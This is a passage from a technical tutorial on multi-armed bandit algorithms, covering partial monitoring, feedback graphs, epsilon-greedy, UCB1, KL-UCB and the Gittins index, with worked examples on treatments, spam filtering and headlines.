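Slivkins uses this reasoning to turn a guarantee that depends on the gaps into one that holds for any gaps. Suppose a rule's regret from each inferior action is at most of order (ln T)/Δ, where Δ is that action's gap. Actions with gaps below some ε together add at most εT to the regret, and the others add at most about K(ln T)/ε. Choosing ε to balance the two totals gives regret of order √(KT ln T).

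### When the learner doesn't see what it earned

Both bounds assume that the learner sees the reward of the action it took. Apple tasting breaks this assumption, because a buyer who discards an apple never finds out whether it was good. Partial monitoring covers such cases by defining the learner's feedback separately from its reward.

Two tables define the problem, and the learner knows both from the start. For each combination of action and outcome, the loss table gives the loss and the feedback table gives the signal the learner receives. In each round, the environment picks an outcome and the learner picks an action without seeing it. The learner then receives only the signal. Regret again compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single action in hindsight.

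Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, give the example of a service that answers questions with a cheap language model and can send any question on to a stronger, more expensive one. They treat the stronger model as always right. If a query to it costs 1 and a wrong answer costs, say, 3, the two tables together look like this:

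| Action | Loss if the cheap answer is right | Loss if it is wrong | What the service sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the cheap answer | 0 | 3 | Nothing |
| Query the stronger model | 1 | 1 | Whether the cheap answer was right |

Problems with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes according to their worst-case regret:

- trivial, with no regret;
- easy, with regret of order √T;
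- hard, with regret of order T^(2/3);
- hopeless, with regret proportional to T.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, no other growth rates are possible. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) proved this for nearly all problems with two outcomes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for any finite number of outcomes. The learner can work out a problem's class from the two tables before the first round.

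### Local and global observability

A problem is trivial if one action is best whatever the outcome. Otherwise its class depends on its pairs of neighbours, which are actions that tie for best under some mix of outcomes. With more than two outcomes, neighbours must tie along a whole boundary between the mixes that favour one and those that favour the other. Sending the cheap answer and querying the stronger model are neighbours because they tie when one cheap answer in three is wrong.

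To choose between neighbours, the learner needs to estimate the difference between their losses, but it doesn't need to know either loss on its own. A problem is locally observable if the signals from the two neighbours themselves are enough to do this, for every pair. It is globally observable if the learner can do it with the help of signals from other actions. Formally, there must be a number w(c, s) for each action c and signal s such that, for every outcome,

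loss of a − loss of b = sum over actions c of w(c, the signal c gives under that outcome)

Local observability requires w to be zero for every action other than a and b. (The definition is slightly looser when some actions can tie for best but never win outright.)

For the answering service, sending the cheap answer loses 1 less than querying if the answer is right, and 2 more if it is wrong. A query reveals whether the answer is right, so the service can estimate this difference in loss by scoring −1 for each right answer and 2 for each wrong one. Since querying is one of the two neighbours, the problem is locally observable, and therefore easy.

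The next example is a spam filter that learns the correct label only by asking the user, and asking is as bad as a wrong guess:

| Action | Loss if the email is spam | Loss if it is legitimate | What the filter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| File as spam | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Ask the user | 1 | 1 | The correct label |

Asking is never the best action, because always guessing the more common label loses at most 1/2 per email on average. Delivering and filing are neighbours, and they tie when half the emails are spam. Delivering loses 1 more than filing if the email is spam and 1 less if it is legitimate. Weighting the user's answers by 1 for "spam" and −1 for "legitimate" reproduces this difference, but no weighting of the signals from delivering and filing can, because neither action's signal ever varies. The problem is therefore globally but not locally observable,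 which makes it hard.

If the filter can't ask for any labels, no method can avoid high regret. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all 10,000 emails are spam or all are legitimate. The filter gets no information about the result, so it is wrong 5,000 times on average, while either always guessing "spam" or always guessing "legitimate" would produce no errors.

Antos and colleagues give a simple test for problems with two outcomes. It orders the actions that can be best by their loss under one of the outcomes. The problem is hard if two neighboring actions in this order both reveal nothing and some other action is informative. If no two neighbors both reveal nothing, the problem is easy.

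### Why a costly informative action raises the rate

With two treatments whose success rates differ by Δ, exploration adds only about 1/Δ to the regret, because each trial of the worse treatment loses only Δ. The spam filter needs about 1/Δ² labels to detect a difference of Δ between its two guesses. Each request for a label loses about 1/2 compared with guessing, however small Δ is, so the total regret is about 1/(2Δ²).

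If the filter queries n emails, it can miss a difference of up to about 1/√n, and the resulting wrong guesses can add regret on the order of T/√n. The queries add about n/2. These two terms balance when n is of order T^(2/3), and the total regret is then also of order T^(2/3).

Suppose the filter asks about the first 142 of 10,000 emails and then always guesses the more common label of those. By a normal approximation, its worst-case regret is about 214, with 71 from the questions and 143 from wrong guesses. This happens when about 53 per cent of the emails are spam or about 53 per cent are legitimate. With a million emails, the number of questions that minimizes worst-case regret is about 3,070, and that regret is about 4,600. Regret therefore grows more than 21 times when the number of emails grows 100 times, whereas at a √T rate it would grow ten times.

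No schedule of questions can achieve a better rate than T^(2/3). If there are too few questions to detect a difference of order T^(−1/3), the filter's guesses can add regret of order T^(2/3), and if there are enough, the questions themselves add regret of that order.

Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the problem's class depends on c, the loss from asking a question. The problem is hard when c is above 1/2 and easy when c is above 0 but no more than 1/2. When c is 0, the filter can ask about every email and have no regret. When c is 1/4, asking is the best action whenever between 25 and 75 per cent of emails are spam. Filing and delivering then never tie for best, so asking is the only neighbour of each.

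When asking for a label adds a loss of only 0.25, an undecided filter should ask. Suppose it files an email with probability 0.3, delivers it with probability 0.3 and asks otherwise. The two guesses contribute 0.3 to its expected loss whatever the email is. If it asks in those cases too, that part of the loss falls to 0.15 and it gets more labels. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) uses this example to motivate an algorithm that adjusts its probabilities in every round to reduce both the loss and the noise in its estimates.

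In hard problems, the learner has to take an action it knows is not the best. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) point out in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that optimism and Thompson sampling, two popular approaches to bandits, can have regret proportional to T in some partial monitoring problems. In the spam example, when asking the user incurs a loss of 1, a rule that takes only actions that might be best would never ask.

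### Feedback graphs

In many problems, each action reveals the losses of some actions and not others. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) represents this with arrows. An arrow from action i to action j, which may be the same action, means that taking i reveals the loss of j. Full feedback has every possible arrow, and bandit feedback has only the arrows from each action to itself.

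The graph determines the growth rate, for horizons of at least K³ rounds and apart from logarithmic factors:

- It is strongly observable if every action either reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by all the others. Regret is then of order √(αT), where α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them.
- It is weakly observable if some action reveals the loss of each action, but at least one action fails the stronger condition. Regret is then of order δ^(1/3) T^(2/3), where δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal the losses of all those that fail it.
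- If no action reveals the loss of some action, regret is proportional to T.

Suppose a news site has 100 headlines, ten on each of ten topics, and showing one headline reveals how the visitor would have responded to all ten on its topic. The largest set of headlines with no arrows between them has one from each topic, so α is 10. Over a million visitors, √(αT) is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 under bandit feedback, where α is 100.

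A learner doesn't always need to see its own loss. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who chooses one of K places to stand each day. Any criminal who sees the officer slips away unnoticed, and at the end of the day the officer gets a report of the crimes committed everywhere else. The officer never learns whether being there prevented a crime. Even so, regret grows only as √(T ln K), as with full feedback, because the officer can find out what happens at any place by standing somewhere else.

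But losing a single arrow can move a problem into a harder class. Suppose a news site can show each visitor either one of nine headlines or a survey that earns nothing and reveals how the visitor would have responded to every headline. If the site also counts the clicks on each headline it shows, it doesn't need the survey, and regret over T visitors is of order √(9T). If the click counter fails for one headline, which removes one arrow, the site can learn about that headline only from the survey, and regret rises to order T^(2/3). For a million visitors, these expressions equal 3,000 and 10,000.

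*Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (Lee and Yoo, November 2026) gives a fast algorithm for the weakly observable case. With a small probability, the algorithm explores by drawing from a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that it regularly observes the loss of every action that doesn't reveal its own. Otherwise, it subtracts a random amount from each action's estimated total loss and takes the action with the lowest result. It estimates the losses of actions that don't reveal their own using only data from exploration rounds.

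Against an adversary, the algorithm's regret is of order T^(2/3). If losses follow fixed distributions and one action is best, its regret is of order (ln T)/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap. The algorithm doesn't need to know which case applies. For ordinary bandits, the corresponding order is (ln T)/Δ. The extra factor of 1/Δ fits the spam example, where each observation adds a fixed loss even when the gap is small.

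Earlier algorithms had similar guarantees, some with fewer factors of ln K, but they had to solve an optimisation problem in every round, test for an adversary, or restart and discard old data. The new algorithm's expected computing time per round grows only as K ln K, regardless of how many arrows the graph has.

### Growth rates by type of feedback

The table gives worst-case regret without constants, and for some rows without logarithmic factors:

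| What the learner sees | Example | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, if one action is best under every outcome | Spam filter with free questions | None |
| Every action's loss | Investor who can look up all share prices | √(T ln K) |
| Every loss except its own | Police officer with a daily crime report | √(T ln K) |
| A strongly observable graph | Headlines that reveal interest in their whole topic | √(αT) |
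| Only its own loss (bandit feedback) | Doctor choosing among K treatments | √(KT) |
| Locally observable signals | Answering service with two language models | √T |
| A weakly observable graph | News site with one broken click counter | δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Signals that are only globally observable | Spam filter whose questions cost more than 1/2 | T^(2/3) |
| Too little to compare some neighbours | Spam filter that never learns a label | T |

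## Random exploration and upper confidence bounds

The greedy rule fails because it can abandon a good action for ever, and two simple changes prevent this. Epsilon-greedy sometimes takes a random action, which keeps worst-case regret to the order of T^(2/3). Upper confidence bound rules favour actions with few trials by adding a bonus to their average rewards. Their regret is close to both lower bounds, √(KT) in the worst case and a multiple of ln T on a fixed problem.

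### Epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy spreads its exploration over the whole run, unlike explore-then-commit, which explores only at the start. Each round runs as follows:

1. With probability ε, the learner draws one of the K actions at random, each equally likely, and takes it.
2. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest average reward so far.
3. It updates the average of the action it took.

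If ε stays constant, regret grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.1 and two treatments that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, one patient in twenty gets the worse treatment by a random draw, however much the doctor has learned. The random draws alone result in 50 fewer recoveries over 10,000 patients and 5,000 fewer over a million. The Lai-Robbins formula gives a loss of 68 for a million patients.

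A smaller ε reduces this loss but leaves the averages less accurate. Foster and Rakhlin find the best balance by bounding the two effects separately. Each random round loses at most 1, so together these rounds lose at most εT. By round t, each action has had about εt/K random trials, so the error in its average is of order √(K/(εt)), ignoring logarithms. In a greedy round, the learner can prefer a worse action only if the errors in the two averages add up to at least the gap, so its loss is at most twice the largest error. Summing 1/√t over T rounds gives about 2√T. Up to constants and logarithms,

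regret ≤ εT + √(KT/ε)

The two terms are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), and each then equals K^(1/3) T^(2/3). For two treatments and 10,000 patients, ε is about 6 per cent.

The bound counts every random round as the largest possible loss. In the running example, exploring at this rate loses only about 29 recoveries, plus whatever the doctor loses by preferring the wrong treatment early on. But the rule keeps exploring at the same rate even when the problem turns out to be easy. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which compares language models with bandit algorithms, calls epsilon-greedy fundamentally inefficient because it doesn't direct its exploration towards the better actions. For example, a treatment that has failed 200 times in a row gets as many random trials as one that is nearly the best.

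### What a decaying rate needs to know

The learner can also lower ε over time. Slivkins gives a schedule in which ε falls roughly as t^(−1/3). It has the same T^(2/3) guarantee, but the guarantee holds at every round, so ε can be set without knowing the horizon.

If ε falls as 1/t, regret can grow as slowly as ln T, but the learner then needs to know a positive lower bound on the smallest gap. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, set ε in round t to the smaller of 1 and cK/(d²t), where d is that lower bound and c is a constant that should exceed about 5.

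With d = 0.1 and c = 5, the doctor chooses at random for the first 1,000 patients and for about 2,300 of the next 9,000, and she loses about 165 recoveries. If she doesn't know the gap and sets d to 0.03 to be safe, she chooses at random for all 10,000 patients and loses 500. If she sets d larger than the true gap, random trials may become too rare to correct an early mistake, and the guarantee no longer applies.

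Auer and colleagues tested this schedule on seven problems with two or ten actions. A well-tuned version nearly always did best among the rules they compared. However, no single value of c worked well on all seven problems, and performance dropped quickly when c was wrong. They also set d to the true gap, which a real learner wouldn't know. The rule did less well on two of the ten-action problems because it explored all the inferior actions equally.

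### Optimism and UCB1

A greedy learner corrects its overestimates but not always its underestimates, so the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty is to prefer estimates that are too high over ones that are too low. The learner treats each action as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows, and takes the one with the highest such estimate. It loses nothing if the action really is that good, and otherwise the results lower the estimate.

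UCB1, which Auer and colleagues introduced, turns this principle into a formula. The learner takes every action once. In each later round t, it computes an index for every action and takes the action with the highest:

index = average reward + √(3 ln t / (2N))

N is the number of times the learner has taken that action. This is Seldin's version, whose bonus is slightly smaller than the original √(2 ln t / N). The bonus shrinks as the learner takes an action more often, but it grows very slowly with t, so the learner eventually retries an action it has stopped using.

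Suppose that after 100 rounds one action has averaged 0.60 over 80 trials and another 0.50 over 20. The greedy rule would take the first. UCB1 computes:

| Average | Trials | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0.59 | 1.09 |

UCB1 takes the action with the lower average because, after only 20 trials, that action's true mean could exceed its observed average by much more than the other action's could. If the average stays at 0.50, UCB1 takes this action 26 times in a row before the other action's index is higher again.

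### Why regret grows only logarithmically

Seldin's proof counts how often UCB1 can take an inferior action a with gap Δ.

**The best action's index is rarely below its true mean.** By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of s rewards falls short of the mean by √(3 ln t / (2s)) or more with probability at most 1/t³. The inequality requires a fixed s, but here the number of trials depends on earlier results. Slivkins therefore imagines that each action's rewards are written on a tape before the first round, and that the learner reads the next one each time it takes the action, so the average of the first s entries doesn't depend on the learner's choices. At most t values of s are possible, so the probability that any of these averages is too low is at most t × 1/t³ = 1/t². Summed over all rounds, these probabilities come to at most π²/6, so the index is below the mean in at most about 1.6 rounds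 on average.

**The inferior action's average is rarely more than one bonus above its true mean.** The same calculation gives another 1.6 rounds on average.

**After enough trials, the inferior action can't win.** In all other rounds, the best action's index is above μ*, and the inferior action's index is below μ(a) plus two bonuses. The inferior action can therefore have the higher index only if two bonuses add up to at least the gap:

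2√(3 ln t / (2N)) ≥ Δ, which means N ≤ 6 ln t / Δ²

Adding the three parts, with 1 for rounding, gives an expected number of uses of at most 6 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3. Multiplying by the gap and summing over the inferior actions gives

regret ≤ sum over inferior actions of [ 6 ln T / Δ(a) + (1 + π²/3) Δ(a) ]

The learner doesn't need to know the gaps or the horizon, because neither appears in the index.

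The same reasoning limits the loss when gaps are tiny. As long as each average is within its bonus of the true mean, the loss in any round is at most twice the bonus of the action taken, and that bonus shrinks each time the learner takes that action. Foster and Rakhlin add up these bonuses to get a bound of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. Epsilon-greedy does worse because its guarantee depends on the accuracy of every average, including those of actions it takes only in random rounds, while UCB1 needs an accurate average only for an action it keeps taking.

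### How loose the bound is

For the two treatments and 10,000 patients, the logarithmic bound is 6 × 9.21 / 0.1 + 0.4, or about 553 lost recoveries. Tossing a coin for every patient would lose 500. The bound is smaller than the loss from coin tossing only beyond about 11,200 patients.

UCB1 does much better than its bound. If both averages equalled their true values, the two indices would be equal after 10,000 patients with about 720 of them given the worse treatment, for a loss of 72. The proof gives 5,526 patients because it covers the case where the worse treatment's average is too high by a full bonus. Without that allowance, the bonus only has to shrink to the size of the gap instead of half the gap, which takes a quarter as many trials, or about 1,380. The better treatment also has a bonus, about 0.04 by the end, which lowers the number to 720.

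Even an estimated loss of 72 is more than the 36 lost by the best fixed-length trial, although that plan relied on knowing the gap. UCB1's advantage appears with more patients. With a million, the same estimate gives a loss of about 190, while epsilon-greedy with ε = (K/T)^(1/3) loses about 630 through its random draws alone.

### KL-UCB

UCB1's bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes the same allowance for chance whatever the success rate. But results vary much less when an action nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, replace the bonus with a direct measure of evidence:

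index = the largest q for which N × kl(average, q) ≤ ln t

The left-hand side is the evidence from N trials against a true mean of q. A value of q is ruled out once this evidence reaches ln t, and KL-UCB's index for each action is the highest success rate not yet ruled out. In the worked choice above, the indices become 0.75 and 0.80, so KL-UCB chooses the same action as UCB1 without assigning either action a success rate above 1.

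This makes the rule match the Lai-Robbins lower bound. An inferior action's index falls to μ* after about ln T / kl(μ(a), μ*) trials, the same number the lower bound requires, while the best action's index is rarely below μ*. Garivier and Cappé prove that the rule matches the bound for success-or-failure rewards as T grows. For other rewards between 0 and 1, the rule still has a better guarantee than UCB, because success-or-failure rewards are the most spread out for a given mean.

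*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) points out that UCB is the same rule as KL-UCB with a cruder measure of evidence, 2(p − q)² in place of kl(p, q). The two measures are nearly equal when p and q are close to one half, so KL-UCB hardly helps with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Over 10,000 patients, its formula gives 451 trials of the worse treatment and UCB's gives 461. The difference is large for rare events. If two headlines are clicked by 1 and 2 per cent of visitors, UCB's formula gives 46,000 trials of the worse one, which is more than the horizon of 10,000, and KL-UCB's gives about 2,950.

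Garivier and Cappé's simulations show the same pattern. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.9, KL-UCB beat UCB by less than the factor of two that the formulas predict. With ten actions whose success rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.1, its advantage was larger. But when rewards could range from 0 to 10 and were usually small, KL-UCB did poorly because it allowed for far more variation than there was. A version designed for that type of reward did much better.

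### Choosing the size of the bonus

A larger bonus makes the proof easier but leads to more exploration. For the running example, four versions compare as follows:

| Bonus | Proved bound on regret | Estimate with averages at their true values |
|---|---|---|
| √(2 ln t / N), the original | 737 | 88 |
| √(3 ln t / (2N)) | 553 | 72 |
| √(ln t / N) | 371 | 54 |
| √(ln t / (2N)) | Outside these proofs | 31 |

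Seldin gives the third version as an exercise. With the smallest bonus, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error to 1/t for each possible number of trials. Adding these limits over the t possible numbers gives 1, so the first step of the proof no longer gives a useful bound.

Garivier and Cappé recommend the smallest bonus in practice and use the corresponding ln t for KL-UCB. Their proof needs ln t + 3 ln ln t, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the version they recommend. The extra term is negligible in theory, but at 10,000 rounds it raises the required evidence from 9.2 to 15.9.

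The last column of the table also leaves out the effect of bad luck, which matters more when the bonus is small. Occasionally the best action does badly at the start, the learner neglects it for a very long time, and regret is of order T. Garivier and Cappé found that averages over 1,000 simulated runs or fewer were unreliable because they often missed these cases, which made risky rules look better than they were. They single out UCB1-Tuned, which adjusts the bonus to the observed variance. Auer and colleagues had reported excellent results for it, although they could not prove a bound. They averaged over only 100 runs, whereas Garivier and Cappé used 50,000 and found that it had a good average but a worrying number of very bad runs.

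Some later rules refine the confidence level instead of just reducing the bonus. *Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies* (Lattimore, 2018) gives one for normally distributed rewards with known variance. The rule's regret matches the Lai-Robbins bound for long horizons, and its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible.

The scale of the rewards can matter more than any of these refinements. The formulas assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a shop that makes up to £100 profit per customer must divide its profits by 100 first. Otherwise, a bonus of 0.3 is negligible next to averages that differ by several pounds, and the rule is almost greedy. If no sale ever makes more than £10, dividing by 100 instead of 10 makes every gap ten times smaller, and the rule explores about 100 times as much.

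An action whose mean is already known needs no bonus. In Seldin's example, a shop offers an established product that half of its customers buy and a new product with an unknown success rate. If only the new product gets a bonus, regret stays below a constant when the new product is better and grows as ln T when it is worse.

### When the horizon is unknown

UCB1 and KL-UCB use the current round t, so they don't need to know the horizon T in advance. Some versions use ln T instead, and Slivkins notes that an overestimate of T is good enough. If a doctor sets T to 100,000 patients but sees only 10,000, the logarithm rises from 9.2 to 11.5, which leads to about 25 per cent more exploration.

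The doubling trick handles rules that depend more heavily on T, such as epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε. The learner runs the rule with a horizon of 1, then restarts with horizons of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the original regret bound grows as √T, the new one is at most about 3.4 times as large. But the learner discards its data at every restart, so at patient 8,192 the doctor would lose the results from all 8,191 earlier patients. Slivkins calls this not very practical. Letting ε decrease with t avoids the restarts.

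### Delayed and batched results

UCB1 assumes that each result arrives before the next choice. In the worked example, it tried the less-tested action 26 times before switching back. If no results had arrived for 200 rounds, the less-tested action would have kept the higher index, and UCB1 would have chosen it all 200 times.

The proof bounds the number of results the learner has seen from an inferior action. With a delay of 200 patients, at most 200 more results can be outstanding at any time. If there are two treatments and their recovery rates differ by 0.1, the delay therefore adds at most 20 lost recoveries to the regret bound. This amount doesn't grow with the horizon, so delay matters most in short trials.

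Batches cause a similar problem. If the doctor gets results only after every 1,000 patients, UCB1 gives all the patients in a batch the same treatment. Returning to the worse treatment then loses 100 recoveries, even if 50 more trials would have been enough. She can spread a batch over several treatments by adding each patient to N as soon as she treats them and updating the average when the result comes in. The bonus is then smaller than the evidence justifies, so the proof no longer applies without changes. Epsilon-greedy includes some random trials in a large batch, but gives all the other patients whichever treatment was ahead when the batch began.

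Successive Elimination suits batches better. It uses all remaining actions equally often, and drops an action when its average plus the bonus falls below another action's average minus the bonus. Slivkins proves that its regret grows at the same rates as UCB1's. But it can be very slow to drop an action. With his bonus of √(2 ln T / N), it takes about 7,400 trials of each treatment to distinguish recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.6. With 10,000 patients, the doctor would therefore usually drop neither treatment and would lose 500 recoveries. Garivier and Cappé also found that rules based on an index generally did better than their elimination counterparts.

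### Drifting rewards

Auer and colleagues note that their guarantees hold even if rewards aren't independent, as long as an action's expected reward stays the same whatever its earlier rewards were. Drift breaks this condition, and old results then reflect a mean that has since changed.

Suppose the better treatment's success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after 5,000 patients, perhaps because an infection has become resistant, while the other treatment stays at 0.5. By then UCB1 has used the better treatment about 4,460 times, and these results keep its average high. By the same approximation as before, about 2,660 of the remaining 5,000 patients still get the weakened treatment, which loses 266 recoveries, compared with 250 if a coin toss decided each patient's treatment.

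If a neglected treatment improves instead, UCB1 can detect the change only by trying that treatment. By the same approximation, it does so for about one patient in 37 after 10,000 patients, but only about one in 4,700 after a million, because a rule with logarithmic regret must make such trials less and less often.

A common remedy is to compute the averages and bonuses from a recent window, such as the last 1,000 patients. In the resistant infection example, the old results drop out of the window after another 1,000 patients. But the learner also discards useful evidence and must keep collecting it again. If the success rates stay at 0.5 and 0.6, a learner with a window of 1,000 gives the worse treatment to about 22 per cent of patients indefinitely. Over 10,000 patients this loses about 220 recoveries, compared with 72 for UCB1 with its full history. A longer window loses fewer recoveries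 while the rates are stable but more after a change, so the right length depends on how often the doctor expects changes.

Constant exploration also makes more sense when rewards drift. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 tries each of two treatments at random on average once in every 20 patients, even after a million patients. The algorithm still needs to give recent results more weight, for example by moving each average a fixed fraction of the way towards every new result. Otherwise, the averages will take thousands of patients to reflect a change that shows up in the random trials.

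## Bayesian methods: Gittins index, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling

Unlike UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, a Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown mean rewards. After each result, the learner updates this distribution to get the posterior. Once the prior is fixed, some policy has the highest expected total reward. In the earlier example with two patients left, working backwards was enough to find that policy.

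### The posterior as a state

Suppose each patient either recovers or does not, and the doctor's prior for a treatment's recovery probability is uniform, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). After s recoveries and f failures, her posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with mean (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). If 6 of 10 patients have recovered, it is Beta(7, 5), with mean 0.583. The posterior depends only on s and f, so the counts for all treatments together form the state of the problem.

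Let m(a) be the posterior mean of treatment a, and let each later patient count γ times as much as the one before. The value of a state, meaning the most she can expect from there on, is then

V(state) = max over a of { m(a) + γ [ m(a) × V(state after a success with a) + (1 − m(a)) × V(state after a failure with a) ] }

Solving this from the last patient backwards gives the Bayes-optimal policy. No other policy has a lower average regret under the same prior.

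The difficulty is the number of states. Each treatment adds two counts, so with K treatments and T patients the number grows roughly as T^(2K). Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give a formula for the number of evaluations:

| Treatments | Patients | Evaluations of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3.8 million |
| 3 | 100 | 1.1 billion |
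| 5 | 100 | 16 trillion |
| 2 | 10,000 | 416 trillion |

### The Gittins index

Allied scientists struggled with the multi-armed bandit problem during the Second World War. In 1974 John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed that one version of it, with K independent arms and geometrically discounted rewards, splits into K single-arm problems.

Their solution gives each action a number that depends only on that action. Suppose the learner can use an uncertain action for as long as it likes, then switch permanently to a sure payment of λ per round. The Gittins index is the λ at which the learner is indifferent between taking the payment at once and trying the action first. Russo (2023), in *Bandit processes and the Gittins Index Theorem*, describes the index as a fair tax, the highest charge per use at which the action is still worth trying.

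An equivalent definition of the index is easier to calculate with. Each rule for when to stop using the action gives a ratio of the expected discounted reward to the expected discounted number of rounds, both counted up to the stopping point. The index is the highest ratio that any stopping rule achieves.

Take an untried treatment with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9. Stopping after one trial gives a ratio of 0.5, the prior mean. Stopping at the first failure does better. Under a uniform prior, the first n trials all succeed with probability 1/(n + 1), so

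expected discounted successes = 1/2 + 0.9/3 + 0.9²/4 + ... ≈ 1.732

expected discounted trials = 1 + 0.9/2 + 0.9²/3 + ... ≈ 2.558

The ratio is 0.677. The best rule also continues if a failure comes after two successes. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, computed its total value as 7.028. A sure payment of 1 per round is worth 10 at this discount factor, so the index is 0.703 per round. The doctor should therefore try the new treatment even if the standard one is known to succeed 70 per cent of the time.

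Their table shows how the index changes with the evidence:

| Results so far | Posterior mean | Index at discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 1 success | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 1 failure | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| 4 successes, 4 failures | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| 49 successes, 49 failures | 0.500 | 0.508 |

The difference between a treatment's index and its mean is the value of the chance to learn about it. This difference shrinks as evidence accumulates and grows with the discount factor, which sets how much future patients count. The untried treatment's index is 0.559 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.870 at 0.99. In Villar and colleagues' table for 0.99, a treatment that has cured one of three patients has a higher index than one that has cured five of ten.

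*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for normally distributed rewards, the Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the posterior as the discount factor γ tends to 1. This quantile is an upper confidence bound, equal at γ = 0.99 to the posterior mean plus 2.33 posterior standard deviations. UCB1 adds a similar bonus, but its designer chooses the size of the bonus, whereas in the Gittins index the discount factor determines it.

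### The theorem and its conditions

The Gittins index theorem states that always taking the action with the highest index maximises expected total discounted reward, under three conditions:

- The actions are independent. A result changes beliefs only about the action that produced it, and unused actions stay exactly as they were.
- Discounting is geometric over an endless horizon, so each round counts γ times as much as the one before.
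- The learner takes one action per round.

It is surprising that an action's index can ignore how good the alternatives are. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, explains why with a game of golf played with several balls. The same argument works with fees:

1. Charge the learner a fee for each use of an action, equal at first to the action's index. Whenever the index falls below the fee, lower the fee to match. By the definition of the index, the learner can at best break even on each action, so under any policy its expected reward is at most the fees it expects to pay.
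2. An action's fee never rises, and its sequence of fees doesn't depend on when the learner uses it. With discounting, the learner pays most in total if it always uses the action with the highest current fee.
3. The index rule does exactly that. It also leaves an action only when the fee has just come down to the index, so it breaks even. Its expected reward therefore equals the largest total of fees that any policy could pay.

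The theorem removes most of the computation. For 100 patients, Villar and colleagues count 4,851 evaluations to build a table of indices, and the same table works for any number of treatments. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) gives the recursion for a single action. If it looks 750 rounds ahead, which is ample for a discount factor of 0.99, the recursion covers about 282,000 states.

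But the conditions exclude many real problems. If two drugs are chemically similar, a result for one changes beliefs about the other. If the number of patients is fixed, the number still to come falls each round, so even unused treatments do not stay as they were. A common substitute, the Whittle index, limits the stopping rule to the rounds that remain. Without discounting, it equals the break-even success rates calculated earlier for up to four rounds. Villar and colleagues' tables extend these rates to 0.811 with 40 rounds left and 0.856 with 80.

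*Optimal Policy for Bernoulli Bandits* compares several methods with optimal policies for long horizons, which it can compute because it uses memory more compactly. The policy of taking the action with the highest Whittle index was nearly optimal, even though up to 10 per cent of its decisions differed from the optimal ones. Every other method in the comparison, including the Gittins index, Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and UCB, did significantly worse.

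*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) calls the theorem fragile but still recommends the index as a design principle. In its main example, a searcher who can keep only one prize already has one worth 10 and can open two boxes for 1 each. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2 and the second contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. A box's index G is the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. For the first box, ½ × (14 − G) = 1 gives 12, and for the second, ⅕ × (18 − G) = 1 gives 13. Under the index rule, the searcher therefore opens the second box first, although opening only the first box would gain more than opening only the second (1.0 against 0.6). Net of the opening fees, starting with the second box gives 11.4 on average and starting with the first gives 11.3.

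### Why an optimal learner can settle on the worse action

A learner that discounts future rewards may stop exploring before it has found the best action, even when it follows the optimal policy for its discounted objective. Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild described it in 1974 for shops that learn which price to charge, showing that a shop that experiments optimally can still end up charging the wrong price for ever. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to a general class of bandit problems in which the Gittins index is optimal.

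Suppose the standard treatment is known to succeed with probability 0.55. The new one actually succeeds with probability 0.6, but the doctor doesn't know this and starts with a uniform prior. At a discount factor of 0.9, the new treatment's Gittins index starts at 0.703, so she tries it. If the first patient doesn't recover, which happens 40 per cent of the time, the index drops to 0.500 and she goes back to the standard treatment. She never returns to the new one, because she learns nothing more about it and its index stays at 0.500.

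Later failures can have the same effect. The new treatment's index is below 0.55 whenever its failures outnumber its successes. By the gambler's ruin formula, this eventually happens with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the optimal policy abandons the better treatment in at least two runs out of three.

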